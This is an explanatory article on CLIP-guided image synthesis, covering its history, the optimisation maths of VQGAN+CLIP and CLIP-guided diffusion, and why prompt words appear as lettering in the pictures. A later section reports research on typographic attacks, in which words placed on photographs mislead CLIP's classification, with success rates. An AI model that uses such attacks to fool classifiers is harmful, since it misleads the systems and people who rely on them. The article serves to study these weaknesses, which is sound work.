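# Prompt words written into images by CLIP-guided image synthesis

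## How CLIP came to be used for making pictures

CLIP-guided image synthesis makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A program starts with a random image and changes it gradually to raise the score it gets from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in January 2021 that measures how well images and captions match. Artists and programmers used the method widely in 2021 and 2022, before image generators that take text directly became freely available. Many of the pictures contained words from the prompt in rough letters, although nobody had asked for lettering.

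### CLIP and its score

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same with a piece of text. The two embeddings have the same length (512 numbers in one widely used version of the model), so a program can compare them directly. OpenAI trained the encoders together on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts, aiming to give each picture and its caption similar embeddings.

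The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. If u is the embedding of an image and v the embedding of a text, then

CLIP score = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

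OpenAI's post announcing *CLIP* describes the training task as a very large multiple-choice question in which the model is given an image and must pick the text that came with it from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. Each training step takes a batch of image and text pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text. Three pairs give a grid of nine similarities, three for true pairs and six for mismatches. Training then adjusts both encoders so that each true pair scores higher relative to the mismatches in its row and column. The "contrastive" in CLIP's name refers to this comparison. With 32,768 pairs, the grid has more than a billion entries, nearly all mismatches. OpenAI had first tried training a network to caption images, but in small and medium-sized experiments the matching task was four to ten times as efficient.

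The task allows the image encoder to use any visible feature that helps to single out the right caption, whether it is a shape, a colour, a style of painting or a printed word.

OpenAI's *CLIP*, the code repository that accompanied the model, includes an example that compares a diagram of CLIP with the captions "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". The program multiplies each cosine similarity by 100 and converts the three results into probabilities that add up to one. "A diagram" gets 0.993, "a dog" 0.004 and "a cat" 0.003. These probabilities imply that the cosine similarity for "a diagram" is only about 0.055 higher than the one for "a dog", but the multiplication by 100 turns that gap into odds of more than 200 to 1.

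Used in this way, CLIP is a classifier that finds the best caption for a fixed picture. To make pictures with CLIP, a program instead keeps the caption fixed and changes the picture to raise the score. Because both encoders are neural networks, the program can calculate how a small change to any part of the image would affect the score. Together, these effects form the gradient, which the program follows step by step. Artists had seen a similar technique in DeepDream, which Google published in 2015. It altered images so that they strongly activated chosen parts of an image classifier, with hallucinatory results. Such classifiers have a fixed list of categories, whereas CLIP accepts any sentence.

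### Generators and diffusion models

Most people who made pictures with CLIP used a second network, already trained to produce images, and adjusted its input rather than the pixels. The most common choice in early 2021 was a generative adversarial network, or GAN. To build one, researchers train two networks against each other. One produces images from random numbers, and the other tries to tell these images from real ones. After training, the first network, called the generator, can decode a latent code, which is a list or grid of numbers, into an image. Different codes give different images, so people could search for a picture by adjusting the code. The two generators that mattered most here were BigGAN and VQGAN. BigGAN takes a list of random numbers and a second list that specifies one of 1,000 categories, such as a breed of dog. VQGAN uses a grid. Each cell holds one entry from a "codebook",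 a finite collection of vectors that the network learned in training, and the decoder builds the picture from these entries.

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to real images and teach a network to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps until a clean picture remains. At each step, a program can use CLIP to calculate how the half-finished image should change to match the prompt better, then shift the next step in that direction.

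A GAN or diffusion model of this sort does not need to be trained on language. BigGAN, for example, was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and could not take a sentence as input. In the combined system, only CLIP's text encoder receives the prompt.

### From The Big Sleep to CLIP-guided diffusion

OpenAI released CLIP's code and trained weights on 5 January 2021. At the same time, it announced but did not release DALL-E, a much larger model trained specifically to produce images from text. People outside the company could see examples of text-to-image generation, but of the two models they could use only CLIP. According to *Alien Dreams*, Charlie Snell's 2021 history of the scene for ML Berkeley, programmers and artists started steering existing image generators with CLIP a day later. Snell singles out Ryan Murdock, who posted as @advadnoun, and the artist Mario Klingemann.

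Murdock's program The Big Sleep, which combined CLIP with BigGAN, followed a couple of weeks later. Its name alludes to DeepDream and to the film noir of the same title. Murdock published it as a Colab notebook, a web page with code that anyone can run on Google's computers. A user typed a prompt, started the program and watched the picture change. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists 18 January as the creation date of another programmer's packaged version, so Murdock's technique was in circulation by then.

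The results were uneven. In *Searching for Bernie*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane reported getting a recognisable "cat singing a sea shanty" after perhaps 20 minutes of computation, but many other runs ended in stripes, neon blobs or plain white. For *Generative Search Engines* (2021), Colton, Smith and colleagues, including Murdock, generated 25 images for each of a range of prompts and counted the ones they would be willing to show people. The share was around 20% for prompts that named a painter's style and about 5% for imagined scenes. Because BigGAN had learned from ImageNet, many of the pictures still looked a bit like a dog or a bird. The researchers were surprised that the method worked at all for prompts such as "The inside of a black hole", since nobody had trained BigGAN to depict anything of the kind.

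Users soon tried the method with generators other than BigGAN. Less than eight hours after OpenAI published DALL-E's image decoder, Murdock was posting pictures made with it and CLIP, according to ML Berkeley. The move to VQGAN, which researchers at Heidelberg University had described in December 2020, made the technique popular. Snell dates the first VQGAN and CLIP experiments by Murdock and Katherine Crowson (@RiversHaveWings) to around early April 2021.

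Accounts differ on who had the idea of combining VQGAN with CLIP. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) credits Crowson. It acknowledges that Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time but did not release it, and says that Murdock declined an invitation to be a co-author. *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)*, a biography on the website of the artists' residency Stochastic Labs, says that Murdock originated the combination. Crowson's version was the one that spread. PyTTI-Tools' *A brief history of PyTTI*, written for a later tool of the same family, describes Crowson's notebook as inspired by Murdock's work and as the source of "a litany of variants", each adding some feature or twist.

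Much of this activity took place on the Discord server of EleutherAI, a volunteer collective of AI researchers. A bot there made pictures for anyone who typed a prompt, and by EleutherAI's count it had made over 35,000 by July 2021. The generator changed again that month. OpenAI released diffusion models trained on ImageNet on 19 July, and on 25 July Crowson had a working method for guiding them with CLIP, as EleutherAI later recalled. A public notebook followed in August. The day after it appeared, Max Woolf reviewed the state of the art on the blog minimaxir and found the notebook's images more realistic and less fantastical than those of VQGAN+CLIP.

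All these methods appealed mainly because they needed no training. VQGAN+CLIP, for example, used two already trained networks unchanged. By contrast, Crowson and colleagues estimated that training even the reduced public version of GLIDE, OpenAI's text-to-image diffusion model, had taken the equivalent of 19,200 hours on a high-end graphics processor. But VQGAN+CLIP was slow to produce images, because each one required its own search. One image took about four minutes on a good gaming card and over fifteen on the older type of processor that came with a free Colab account.

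Crowson and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well pictures matched their prompts. VQGAN+CLIP averaged 4.6, against 3.3 for the better of two GLIDE variants and 2.7 for minDALL-E, an independent imitation of DALL-E. The researchers chose the prompts themselves and used only twelve. The comparison also left out the full-size DALL-E and GLIDE, which OpenAI had refused to let them use. Even so, the ratings help explain why so many people used a slow, improvised method.

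By 2022 more than a dozen commercial apps offered VQGAN+CLIP as a service. Crowson and colleagues report over 10 million uses across sites that included NightCafe and Wombo Art. They also mention sales of more than 500 NFTs (blockchain certificates of ownership for digital works) for images made with the method. Established artists also used the method. In *CLIP Art and The New Aesthetics of AI* (2022), the curator Luba Elliott describes Klingemann's project Botto, which generates images, takes account of votes from a community of followers, and made $1 million in sales within weeks of its launch.

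### Words in the pictures

With so many people trying out prompts, users soon learned that CLIP treated a prompt as a caption rather than an instruction, and gave high scores to images resembling those with such captions on the web. The best-known trick of the period, found by a member of EleutherAI's server, was to add "unreal engine" to a prompt, which made the pictures look far more polished. It worked because the Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and the web is full of impressive game images whose captions mention it.

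The same breadth of association could produce things the user had not intended. Woolf started VQGAN+CLIP from a photograph of himself and gave it the prompt "Starry Night by Vincent Van Gogh", hoping to transfer the painting's style. The picture took on the right colours and brushwork, but it also showed Woolf with a beard.

Another common surprise was that the pictures contained written words. Colton and colleagues show a picture that The Big Sleep made for the prompt "A galaxy funfair ride", with the word "galaxy" written into it, and say this "is not uncommon". That example is not very puzzling on its own, since a real funfair ride might well display its name on a sign. The effect is clearer with shorter prompts. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) gave VQGAN+CLIP single words. The picture for "peas" shows both peas and the letters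 of the word. The letters of the prompt also appeared for "police", and for "time" and "focus", which do not name objects.

The generator alone cannot have produced these letters. BigGAN and VQGAN can both produce letter-like shapes, but neither receives the prompt, so the information about which word to write must come through the CLIP score. For this to work, CLIP must give a picture containing the word "peas" a higher score for the caption "peas" than the same picture without the word, and the search must be able to get from random noise to something like the right letters by small improvements.

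This raises the question of why lettering increases the score, and why the search produces lettering instead of more peas. It also raises the question of whether CLIP's image encoder distinguishes an object from its written name. People who wanted a picture of only peas had the more practical problem of keeping the letters out.

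## How CLIP's gradient shapes an image

VQGAN+CLIP and CLIP-guided diffusion both follow the gradient of the CLIP score. VQGAN+CLIP uses it to change the latent code, while CLIP-guided diffusion uses it to change a noisy image as a diffusion model removes the noise.

### VQGAN+CLIP step by step

A run of VQGAN+CLIP goes as follows:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding. The program does this once, and the embedding then serves as a fixed target.
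2. The program fills VQGAN's grid with randomly chosen codebook entries. To edit an existing picture, it uses VQGAN's own encoder to turn that picture into a grid instead.
3. VQGAN's decoder turns the grid into an image.
4. The program takes many random crops of the image, called cutouts, distorts them and resizes them to fit CLIP's input.
5. CLIP's image encoder turns each cutout into an embedding. The program measures how far each one lies from the prompt's embedding and averages the distances. The average is the loss, the number that the search has to reduce.
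6. Working backwards through CLIP, the cutouts and the decoder, the program calculates how each number in the grid affects the loss. This calculation is known as backpropagation. The program then shifts all the numbers slightly to reduce the loss and returns to step 3.

Only the grid changes during a run. In one common version of VQGAN, each grid cell corresponds to a 16-by-16-pixel square, and the codebook has 16,384 entries. A 400-by-400-pixel picture therefore has 625 cells.

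Crowson and colleagues ran 400 rounds of the cycle for each picture in their paper. Schölzel (2022) experimented with the method in *CLIP-Guided Image Synthesis* and found that 500 rounds usually gave stable and attractive results. Every round produces a complete picture, so users did not have to wait for the end of a run. Crowson and colleagues observed that many people stopped early, edited the picture by hand and restarted from there.

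For step 6, the researchers used Adam, a standard optimization method that adjusts the step for each number according to running averages of its past gradients. They set the learning rate to 0.15, so a number whose gradient stays about the same moves by about 0.15 per round. They used the usual values, 0.9 and 0.999, for the two settings that control the running averages.

The method also accepts several prompts at once. The program computes a loss for each prompt and adds the losses. Crowson and colleagues combined "A watercolor painting" with "A baseball game" this way and got a picture much like the one for the single prompt "A watercolor painting of a baseball game".

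### Measuring the distance to the prompt

The loss in step 5 depends on the angle between the two embeddings. The program first scales both to length 1. If u is the scaled embedding of a cutout and v that of the prompt, the loss for the cutout is

loss = 2 · (arcsin(|u − v| / 2))²

Two vectors of length 1 with an angle θ between them lie 2 sin(θ/2) apart. The arcsine of half that distance is θ/2, so the whole expression equals θ²/2, with θ in radians. Crowson and colleagues call this the squared spherical distance, because θ is the distance between the two points along the sphere's surface. The same formula appears in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmagic.models.editors.disco_diffusion.guider*, which reimplements Disco Diffusion, a popular program for CLIP-guided diffusion. The CLIP score is the cosine of θ, so a higher score for a cutout means a lower loss.

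The loss would be zero if the two embeddings pointed in the same direction, but in practice they never come close, because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space. *clip2latent* (Pinkney and Li, 2022) reports that even a well-matched image and text typically score only 0.3 to 0.4. Raising the score from 0.2 to 0.3 narrows the angle from about 78 to 73 degrees and lowers the loss from 0.94 to 0.80.

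### Searching a grid of codebook entries

VQGAN's decoder works with entries from the codebook, but gradient descent needs numbers that it can change gradually. The program therefore keeps a freely adjustable vector for each cell. Before decoding, it replaces each of these vectors with the nearest codebook entry:

z_q = the entry z_k in the codebook for which |z − z_k| is smallest

where z is the adjustable vector for one cell. The replacement creates a problem for backpropagation. Suppose that the vectors were single numbers and that the codebook contained only 0 and 1. A cell with the value 0.40 would decode as 0, and so would a cell with 0.45. Because the small change has no effect on the picture, the true gradient is zero and the search would never move.

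The usual solution is a "straight-through estimator". The program decodes the picture from the codebook entry, calculates the gradient for that entry, and applies it to the adjustable vector as if the vector had not been replaced. In the example, the value can rise from 0.40 to 0.45 and beyond without changing the picture. Once it passes 0.5, the cell switches to the other entry and that part of the picture changes.

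An earlier version of the method, which Crowson and colleagues call codebook sampling, instead adjusted the probability of each codebook entry in each cell. They found it too slow for interactive use, and its pictures often looked muddled.

Even with the newer version, the pictures tended to lack structure and to contain patches of unwanted texture. To counter this, Crowson and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

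Loss = L_CLIP + α · (1/N) · Σ Z_i²

L_CLIP is the average distance from step 5, Z_i are the N numbers in the latent code, and α sets the weight of the new term, an L2 regularizer. The regularizer penalizes large numbers in the latent code, so a number stays far from zero only if this lowers the CLIP loss enough to outweigh the penalty. The researchers reduced the term gradually during the run. In their side-by-side examples, the pictures made with the regularizer have finer detail and a clearer structure. The term does not depend on the prompt and carries no information about what the picture should show.

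### Cutouts and augmentations

The program uses cutouts partly because CLIP accepts only small images, 224 by 224 pixels in several common versions. Schölzel points out that VQGAN produces larger pictures. If the program only shrank the whole picture, it would lose fine detail before the image reached CLIP.

The second purpose is to reduce noise, because Crowson and colleagues found that the gradient from a single image is quite noisy. Cropping or slightly distorting a picture usually leaves its subject recognisable, so they average the loss over many altered copies. If the errors in the copies' gradients were independent, averaging over 32 copies would reduce them by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. A crop can miss the main subject, but Crowson and colleagues report that this caused no problems in practice.

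The further distortions are called augmentations, a term from the training of image classifiers. For the pictures in the paper, the program applied five kinds at random:

- horizontal flips
- affine transformations, such as small rotations and shifts
- changes of perspective, as if the viewer looked at the picture from an angle
- changes of colour
- added noise

Crowson and colleagues tested the augmentations by comparing pictures made with none of them, with only one, and with all. They report that affine transformations reduced clutter and unwanted repetition of the subject, changes of perspective made three-dimensional shapes more consistent, and noise helped to separate the foreground from the background. They describe no separate effect for flips or colour changes. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, without ratings or measurements, so it shows the kind of difference an augmentation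 can make but not how reliably.

### CLIP-guided diffusion

A diffusion model already has a procedure for turning noise into a picture, so it does not need a search through latent codes. Let x_t be the noisy image at step t. The model estimates the noise in x_t, and from this the program calculates a mean μ(x_t) and a variance Σ(x_t) for the next, slightly cleaner image. The program draws that image at random from the resulting distribution and repeats the procedure. The mean and the variance each have one entry for every colour value of every pixel.

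CLIP guidance shifts the mean before the program draws the next image. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, describe the update. For a diffusion model that takes no text, it is

μ̂(x_t) = μ(x_t) + s · Σ(x_t) · ∇(f(x_t) · g(c))

Here f(x_t) is CLIP's embedding of the image, g(c) is its embedding of the caption, ∇ is the gradient with respect to x_t, and s is the guidance scale. Guidance has the most effect early, while the picture's layout is forming, because the variance is larger when the image is noisier. The later program *CLIP Guided Diffusion, version 2*, by Katherine Crowson (crowsonkb), takes smaller steps at this stage so that guidance cannot disturb any one step too much.

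The update adapts an older technique called classifier guidance, which uses a classifier in place of CLIP. Dieleman (2022), in *Guidance*, derives it from Bayes' rule. For an image x and a label y,

log p(x | y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x) − log p(y)

The last term does not depend on the image, so it disappears when one takes the gradient:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The first term on the right, which the diffusion model learns, points towards more plausible images. The second term comes from the classifier and points towards images that fit the label. Multiplying the second term by s means aiming to sample images in proportion to p(x) · p(y | x)^s. Suppose two images are equally plausible under the diffusion model, and the classifier gives the label a probability of 60% for the first and 30% for the second. At a scale of 1, the first image is twice as likely as the second.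 At a scale of 3 it is 8 times as likely, and at 10 it is more than 1,000 times as likely.

A high scale therefore produces pictures that match the label more closely and vary less. With CLIP, the product of the embeddings replaces log p(y | x). The same trade-off applies, as does the risk that too large an s makes the score outweigh the diffusion model's contribution, which keeps the picture plausible. CLIP guidance remains in use, and *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that raising its strength makes features matching the prompt more pronounced.

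People found suitable scales by trial and error. In the instructions for a packaged version of Crowson's program, afiaka87 recommends 1,000 to 2,000 for most available diffusion models but about 5 for the smallest one, and says the reasons for the difference are unclear. Crowson's second version starts from 2,000 and automatically multiplies the scale for larger images. For example, an image of 1024 by 768 pixels gets three times the scale of one of 512 by 512.

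### Why noise is a problem for CLIP

The formula depends on CLIP producing a useful embedding of x_t. But x_t starts as pure random noise and stays noisy for most of the process, whereas OpenAI trained CLIP on ordinary images from the web. CLIP's embedding of an image that is nearly all noise contains little information about the final picture, so its gradient is unreliable. Classifier guidance avoids this problem by using classifiers trained on noisy images, but OpenAI had not trained its released versions of CLIP this way.

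The public programs worked around this by giving CLIP an estimate of the finished picture. A noisy image is a weighted sum of a clean image and noise, so the program can subtract the noise that the diffusion model has estimated:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t

In this formula, ε is the estimated noise and ᾱ_t measures how much of the clean image remains in x_t. ᾱ_t rises from nearly 0 at the start of the process to nearly 1 at the end. *Composite Diffusion* (2023) uses the same estimate and notes that training a new CLIP on noisy images is often impractical.

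In OpenMMLab's code, the program then mixes the estimate x̂₀ with the noisy image, giving the estimate a weight of √(1 − ᾱ_t). When ᾱ_t is 0.19, this weight is 0.9, so CLIP receives mostly the estimate. The weight falls to 0.1 when ᾱ_t reaches 0.99, but by then the image is almost clean. The program takes cutouts of the mixture, computes their squared spherical distance from the prompt and multiplies this loss by the guidance scale. It then backpropagates through the cutouts, the mixture and the diffusion model to find how x_t should change. If the shift is too large on average, the program scales it down.

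By default, OpenMMLab's version uses 64 cutouts per step. During the first 400 of 1,000 steps, three quarters show the whole frame and one quarter are smaller crops; for the remaining 600, the proportions are reversed. The prompt therefore mainly influences the overall layout at first and the details later. The loss also includes a penalty for colour values outside the permitted range, and users can add a second penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels to make the picture smoother.

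Using the estimate of the finished picture only partly solves the problem. Early in the process, the diffusion model has little information to work from and its estimate is blurry, so it too is unlike the images on which OpenAI trained CLIP. Nichol and colleagues suggest that this is largely why the public programs needed so many augmentations and additional losses to produce recognisable pictures. To avoid the problem, they trained a version of CLIP on noisy images.

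### What the score leaves open

In both methods, the gradient indicates how to change the current picture to raise its score. The loss does not specify how the picture should reach a high score. If a photograph of a lighthouse and a strange texture get the same score for "a lighthouse", the search does not favor the photograph.

Dieleman explains that a classifier can do well while ignoring most of the information in an image, because most of it is irrelevant to the label. The classifier's gradient with respect to the image can therefore point in arbitrary or even adversarial directions. An adversarial image gets a strong response from a network for reasons that people cannot recognise. Such images are easy to find because even a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and many tiny changes to them can add up to a large change in the score.

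The limits on what the generator can produce, together with the augmentations, do most to keep the search away from such images. *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) tested these influences with a program that has no trained generator. The program, also called CLIPDraw, makes drawings from partly transparent curves, each with three to five control points, a thickness and a colour. It scatters a fixed number of curves at random over a white background and then repeats the following cycle. It renders the curves as an image, makes several copies, and gives each copy a random change of perspective and a random crop. CLIP's image encoder embeds every copy, and the program adds up the cosine distances between these embeddings and the prompt's embedding. The program then backpropagates through the rendering to calculate how to move, thicken or recolour each curve to reduce the total.

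The researchers compared four versions of the search on the same prompts, running each for 250 steps. CLIPDraw had 256 curves and used eight altered copies of the drawing per step.

| Version | What the program adjusts | Augmentations | Result according to Frans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDraw | curves | yes | varied drawings that people can recognise |
| Pixel optimization | the colour of every pixel | yes | interesting textures, but no coherent shapes |
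| BigGAN | BigGAN's latent code | as in The Big Sleep | high-resolution images, but failures on prompts outside BigGAN's range |
| CLIPDraw without augmentation | curves | no | high scores, but nonsense to a human viewer |

The last version is the same as the first but without the augmentations. Its drawings got high CLIP scores, but people could not tell what they were meant to show. A high CLIP score therefore does not guarantee a recognisable picture, even when the program can draw only with a few hundred curves. Frans and colleagues do not report the scores, and they judged the results by eye. They did not hand-pick the examples for this comparison, although they did hand-pick the other illustrations in their paper.

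Augmentations help because they change what the search has to achieve. Without them, the program looks for a picture x with a high score. With them, it looks for a picture with a high average score over many random distortions T:

maximise the average of score(T(x), prompt) over random T

If an arrangement of lines scores highly only when every line is in exactly the right place, its score will usually drop when the program crops or tilts the drawing. A recognisable cat still looks like a cat after the same distortions, so its score stays high. Later researchers took the same precaution. *Blending-NeRF* (2023), a paper on editing three-dimensional scenes with CLIP, applies random perspective changes.

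Augmentations are not enough on their own. The pixel version used the same ones as CLIPDraw but could give every pixel any colour, and it produced textures. Curves make the program use outlines and larger shapes, and this effect is stronger with fewer curves. Given only 16 for "The Eiffel Tower", CLIPDraw drew a tower of a few straight lines. With more curves, it added shading, depth and a background. A trained generator such as BigGAN keeps the search close to its training photographs, which makes the pictures coherent but rules out many subjects.

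A generator does not entirely remove the problem. Pinkney and Li worked with StyleGAN, a GAN that produces very realistic faces, and compared the average CLIP scores of several ways of making pictures for 64 prompts. Searching directly for the latent code with the highest score gave an average of 0.321. Their own method, which trains a diffusion model to produce latent codes, reached 0.316, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 reached 0.291. The direct search scored highest, but its pictures had visible flaws that Pinkney and Li's method largely avoided. Differences this small are a poor guide to which picture a person would prefer. Part of the direct search's lead is also to be expected, since only that method adjusted each picture by following the gradient of the score.

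Generators and augmentations can rule out pictures whose CLIP score drops sharply when they are cropped or tilted, but they do not test whether a picture shows its subject the way the user intended. Large letters, for instance, can stay legible after a moderate crop or tilt. Even with augmentations on, CLIPDraw's drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" contains shapes resembling the word "Yeti" in its top right corner.

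## How CLIP's image encoder reads words

The letters in CLIPDraw's yeti picture could raise its score only if CLIP's image encoder responds to lettering. The encoder receives only the colour values of the pixels, and OpenAI did not add optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and transcribes text in images. Even so, the encoder reads in the sense that its output depends on the meaning of words in the picture. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 4 March 2021) examines how it does this and credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP at OpenAI, with noticing it first.

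### Neurons for a thing and its name

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a number, its activation, and researchers can learn what it responds to by looking for pictures that make this number large. Goh and colleagues did this for the last convolutional layer in four versions of CLIP's image encoder. They also made images of English words and recorded which words activated each neuron most.

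One neuron in CLIP's image encoder responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, drawings of the character, and a picture of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Goh and colleagues call these neurons multimodal and compare them to cells in the human brain that, according to a 2005 letter in *Nature*, respond to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. In Inception v1, an older image classifier, the closest equivalent they show is a neuron that responds to photographed faces but barely to drawn faces or text.

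Other neurons respond to spelling. Goh and colleagues found one for the ending "-ing", whose activation depends roughly on the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter changes that separate one string from another. It therefore responds to similar spellings as well as to the exact letters, and it still responds when the font size changes or the text is rotated. They suspect that such typographic neurons help CLIP represent words it cannot fully read.

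To test whether the encoder captures relations between words, the researchers gave it pictures of words and compared the activations. They first subtracted the average activation for 10,000 English words, because all pictures of black text on a white background produce similar activations. Without this step, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, which is little evidence of a relation between their meanings. After it, the nearest neighbours of "Xbox" include "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation", but also "Box" and "Lightbox", so the activations reflect both meaning and spelling. They also reflect prejudices in the training data, since even after the subtraction "Terrorist" has a similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest for any word that does not contain "terror".

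The encoder reads little outside the Latin alphabet. A neuron for positive expressions responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and the Indonesian "Selamat", although OpenAI had filtered the training data for English. Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing activates neurons for the corresponding regions, but Goh and colleagues found no word in a non-Latin script whose meaning the encoder captured.

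Goh and colleagues also made feature visualizations, which are images optimized to activate a chosen neuron. The one for a neuron associated with South Africa contained the text "Imbewu". The researchers did not know the word and later learned that it is the name of a South African television drama. This method resembles CLIP-guided synthesis, except that it raises the activation of one neuron instead of the CLIP score. There was no prompt, so the word must have come from associations the image encoder had learned.

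### How accurately the encoder reads

OpenAI tested how well CLIP reads text in images in the paper that introduced it, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). In most of the tests, CLIP picked the best caption from a list without further training. It was right for 90.0% of the images in IIIT5K, a collection of single words cropped from photographs. Its accuracy was only 51.0% on house numbers from street photographs, where repeated digits and blurry images caused errors.

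CLIP reached 88.4% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, while a simple classifier working directly on the pixels gets 92.5%. The researchers searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling MNIST digits, whereas digitally rendered text was common. The encoder seems to read best the kinds of writing that appeared often in its training data.

In another test, the researchers rendered sentences from SST-2, a dataset of sentences labelled as positive or negative, as images. They trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, on CLIP's representations of these images. It was right 80.5% of the time, about the same as a classifier based on averaged word vectors. The best of 56 other image models reached 59.0%. Averaging word vectors discards word order, so the result shows that CLIP captures the content of rendered sentences but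 doesn't show that it captures their grammar.

### Typographic attacks

If the encoder responds to both objects and their written names, a misleading label can change how CLIP classifies a picture. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. In their first examples, they stuck handwritten labels on everyday objects, such as an apple.

To measure success rates, they automated the attack. A program placed a word at the same eight positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, always in the same style. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's features then assigned each image to an ImageNet category. An attack counted as successful if the target category was the classifier's top prediction after the attack but not before. Without added text, the classifier labeled 74.2% of the images correctly.

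| Text added | Target category | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attack worked on 97% of images. In one example, the word "pizza" on a photograph of a chihuahua raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7% and lowered that of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5%.

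"Meow" and the dollar signs are the most informative cases because neither names its target category. The classifier cannot be matching letters with a label, so these attacks must work through associations in CLIP's features. The success rates may not hold for arbitrary words, because the researchers chose their texts by looking for neurons sensitive to particular words and by searching the ImageNet category names for effective ones.

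Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, avoided this selection. They took 274 pictures and 150 words and put every word on every picture, once, in red letters at the centre. The words comprised 12 broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 more specific ones, such as "dog". CLIP then chose a caption of the form "a photo of a ..." from either the broad or the specific labels. The researchers counted how often the added word changed CLIP's choice:

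| Labels CLIP could choose from | Broad word added | Specific word added |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 92.8% | 28.3% |
| Specific | 41.2% | 74.0% |

The rates are highest when the added word is one of the labels. In the other two cases, CLIP cannot output the written word, but its new label often fits the word's meaning. When a specific word changed the broad label, the new label was the word's category 36.3% of the time (for example, "animal" for "dog"), compared with about 8% for a random choice among 12 labels.

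Some of the changes have nothing to do with meaning, since red letters across the middle of a picture evidently disturb the classification even if they spell nothing. In a separate test, the word "animal" changed the label in 57.7% of cases, the invented words "atipol" and "alipil" in 26.6% and 28.5%, and the string "mzwxnmsczp" in 18.3%.

The wording of the captions also affects the rate. With specific words and labels, captions of the form "a text that says ..." raised it from 74.0% to 88.2%, while captions that mentioned both the added word and the pictured object lowered it to 34.9%. Part of the effect therefore comes from captions that don't specify whether they describe the writing or the scene, but clearer captions did not eliminate it.

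In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) tried many variations on single pictures. A small "bike" label on a photograph of a Model T Ford made CLIP less certain but did not change its answer, while larger labels did. CLIP classified an apple labelled "beetle" as "bee" when "beetle" was not among the available categories. When they built letters out of pictures of spider webs, CLIP answered "spider web" rather than the word the letters spelled. These examples give no success rates, but they suggest that size and legibility influence how much a word affects CLIP's answer relative to the rest of the picture.

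### Where the ability comes from

OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with their captions, not to transcribe text. Reading helps with matching because captions on the web often repeat words that are visible in the image. For example, a photograph of a book cover may have the book's title as its caption. Reading the title is more useful for picking that caption out of 32,768 than recognising that the object is a book.

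Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how common such captions are. OpenAI never published CLIP's training data, so they used LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. They ran text-recognition software on all of them and compared the results with the captions:

- 54.6% of the images contain text.
- 33.4% contain at least one word that also appears in the caption.
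- 15.4% of all caption words appear in the image, or 30.5% if near matches count, since the software misspells some words.

These figures may overstate how often captions repeat visible text across the web. The creators of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs with a CLIP score below 0.28, and this filter is more likely to keep images that contain words from their captions. Lin and colleagues therefore also examined CC12M, a smaller collection assembled without CLIP. Text appears in 37.1% of its images, and 6.2% of its caption words are visible in the images (16.8% with near matches). Repetition is less common in CC12M but still frequent enough to be useful in training.

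To measure how much the words contribute to the CLIP score, the researchers took words that appeared in both image and caption and removed them from the image by inpainting, which fills an area to match its surroundings. The average score fell from 0.336 to 0.299. As a control, they inpainted areas with the positions and shapes of text in other images, and the score fell only to 0.334, so most of the drop comes from losing the words rather than from damage to the picture. Larger text did not generally go with higher scores, and even small text could dominate the score. Removing text raised the score for some images, for example when the text was a watermark unrelated to the caption.

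Lin and colleagues also scored pictures of single words on a plain background, using the same word as the caption. OpenAI's CLIP gave these pictures an average score of 0.317. Images without text in LAION-2B, from which CLIP had already filtered out poor matches, averaged 0.322 with their own captions. A picture of a word can thus score about as high as an ordinary picture with a suitable caption. The comparison is rough because the LAION-2B captions are usually longer than one word.

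The best evidence for the role of the captions comes from training new models. Lin and colleagues trained several small versions of CLIP on three million image-caption pairs each and tested how well they classified ImageNet photographs. A model trained on randomly chosen pairs was right 20.4% of the time. One trained only on images without text was right 22.8% of the time. One trained only on images with text was right just 7.1% of the time, although it gave the highest scores to pictures of words.

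Text in the images did little harm unless the captions repeated it. With images that contained text but shared no words with their captions, accuracy was 19.3%. When every word of the caption appeared in the image, accuracy was 1.2%. A model can match such pairs by reading alone, so it has little need to learn what objects look like.

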